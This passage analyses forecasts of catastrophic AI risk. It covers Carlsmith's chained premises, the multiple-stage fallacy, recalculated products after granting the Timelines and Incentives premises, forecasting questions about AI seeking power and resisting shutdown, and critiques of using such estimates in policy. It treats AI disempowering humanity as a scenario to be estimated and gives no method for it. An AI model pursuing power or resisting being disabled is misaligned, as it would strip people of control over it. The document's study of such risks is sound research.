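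The reversed version would be a poor test even with new forecasters. Someone who understates a 95% chance that a step happens as 85% will overstate the 5% chance that it doesn't as 15%, so both versions imply the same risk. Carlsmith didn't think the exercise did much to remove bias, though he found the cross-check somewhat helpful.

A proper trial would give the short and long versions to different readers who hadn't seen Carlsmith's numbers. If the short version produced a higher estimate, believers in the multiple-stage fallacy would say that the long version's estimate was too low. Carlsmith's reply is that when an argument has few premises, readers can overlook how many things it requires. The last premise of his short version is that deployed systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. This requires the systems to cause enormous damage, people to fail to contain them, the loss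 of power to become permanent, and the result to be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. A reader who treats this as one event and gives it 50% gets a total of 11%, perhaps without considering each condition.

He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also thinks it might be valuable to expand the argument into more premises to expose any hidden conditions, although he didn't try this. A trial should include such a version. If three premises give 10%, six give 5% and twelve give 1%, the forecasters' answers depend heavily on the number of premises, and the survey gives no reason to prefer six.

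### Granting Timelines and Incentives

Some steps of a chain eventually come true or fail, and forecasters can then compare the conditional probabilities they gave earlier with what they now believe. Yudkowsky did this when he compared Trump's market odds with Silver's probabilities for the last two stages. For Carlsmith's chain, Timelines and Incentives are the premises closest to being settled.

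As of December 2026, Timelines is largely met. AI systems now outperform leading specialists at some tasks in mathematics and computer security, and Carlsmith's examples of tasks that bring power include scientific research and hacking. They also work as agents, carrying out plans that would take a skilled person a day or more. Strategic awareness is the least certain part of the definition. Systems can describe how money, access or influence would help them reach a goal, but it is harder to establish how far this understanding guides their plans.

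The evidence for Incentives is also strong. Carlsmith's 20% doubt came mainly from the possibility that companies would get most of the benefits from collections of specialised systems that don't plan or understand power. Developers are instead competing to sell general-purpose agents that can handle long tasks with little supervision. Specialised tools are still useful, but the premise allows for that.

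If both premises are granted, Carlsmith's original numbers for the other four give

40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%

and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023 give

58% × 25% × 5% × 40% = 0.29%

The first result is 1.9 times Carlsmith's original product, and the second is 1.4 times the 0.21% from the superforecasters' medians. Someone who still has doubts and gives Timelines 90% and Incentives 95% would get 8.4% and 0.25%. The remaining uncertainty about these two premises therefore matters little compared with the disagreement about the rest. The two estimates differed by a factor of 25 before and now differ by a factor of 34.

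The first two premises now look true, but that is almost no evidence about who is right on the last four. The superforecasters' medians put the chance of both at 72%, and Carlsmith put it at 52%, so the outcome favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.4. They also gave a much lower probability to catastrophe than Carlsmith did.

Granting the premises doesn't close a gap either, because a coherent forecaster raises the direct figure for the chain event in the same proportion as the product. The superforecasters' 1% total should become 1.4%, still nearly five times the product of their medians. If a forecaster's direct figure instead rises fourfold when the premises come true, she may have underestimated how much their truth would raise her estimates of the later ones. She may also have learned other things in the meantime, such as that Timelines was met decades before the 2070 deadline,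 which leaves more time for the remaining steps than Carlsmith had to assume in his original figures.

To separate these causes, researchers need to ask people for conditional probabilities in advance and then question the same people again. *Conditional Trees* provides questions they could use. McCaslin and colleagues turned interviewees' answers into 75 questions with definite resolution criteria and asked eight superforecasters how each outcome would change their estimate of extinction risk. One question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI after it seeks power. Another, which resolves in 2030, lists several ways AI systems might restrict people's lives, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

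McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to. If forecasters consistently change their minds more than expected, that would be direct evidence for Yudkowsky's suspicion that people can't fully imagine earlier steps having happened. The study's final outcome, a human population below 5,000, is narrower than Carlsmith's catastrophe, but the same method would work for his premises if they were defined more precisely. Carlsmith says they are too imprecise for a prediction market, and it would be hard to decide on what date Alignment Difficulty had become true.

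### Coherence and accuracy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), reject using any of these estimates in policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and the frequency of smaller impacts. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a suitable set of past cases nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their estimates as guesses. They cite a late 2022 forecasting tournament in which a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

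Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the correct probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. She overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet this hardly affects her score, because such events are a small share of what she forecasts. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that she is worse under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

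Comparing a direct figure with a product avoids this problem because it tests coherence rather than accuracy, so it needs no past cases or outcomes. If the forecaster who never goes below 1% considers three steps with a 10% chance each, her product is 0.1% but her direct figure is 1%. This tenfold gap reveals the inconsistency after four questions instead of 100 million.

That responds to the charge that nobody can test such forecasts at all, but not to the objection about policy. A government can't find out whether the risk is 12% or 0.38% by learning that both groups are coherent. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who work on AI or join forecasting communities tend to be unusually worried about it. A gap between the chained and holistic estimates can't reveal that kind of general bias. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a relevant record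 on them. The Timelines premise could qualify if someone defined it precisely, but the last three premises could not.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) responds to the shortage of data differently, by adapting a method that engineers use for nuclear power plants and spacecraft. Assessors divide each scenario into steps, record their evidence and assumptions, and place the likelihoods in broad bands instead of giving exact percentages. They work forwards from an AI system's abilities to possible harms and backwards from harms to possible causes. Working backwards could reveal routes that a chain built forwards had missed. The bands are less helpful for studying gaps, since a band that covers a factor of 10 can easily hide a threefold gap.

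When members of a team give very different estimates, they follow a procedure based on the Delphi technique, in which experts compare their reasoning and then revise their answers. Wisakanto and colleagues tell them to choose the highest reasonable estimates, so that the team doesn't understate the risk. This is a sensible precaution for a safety assessment, but it could inflate a chained product if the team did it at every step. Suppose one assessor gives 60% to the first three of six steps and 40% to the others, and a colleague does the reverse. Each assessor's product is 1.4%, but taking the higher number at every step gives 4.7%. If both assessors also judged the chain event directly at 1.4%, the team would appear to have a gap of 0.3, although neither assessor had one. Researchers studying the gap would therefore need each assessor's estimates from before the discussion.
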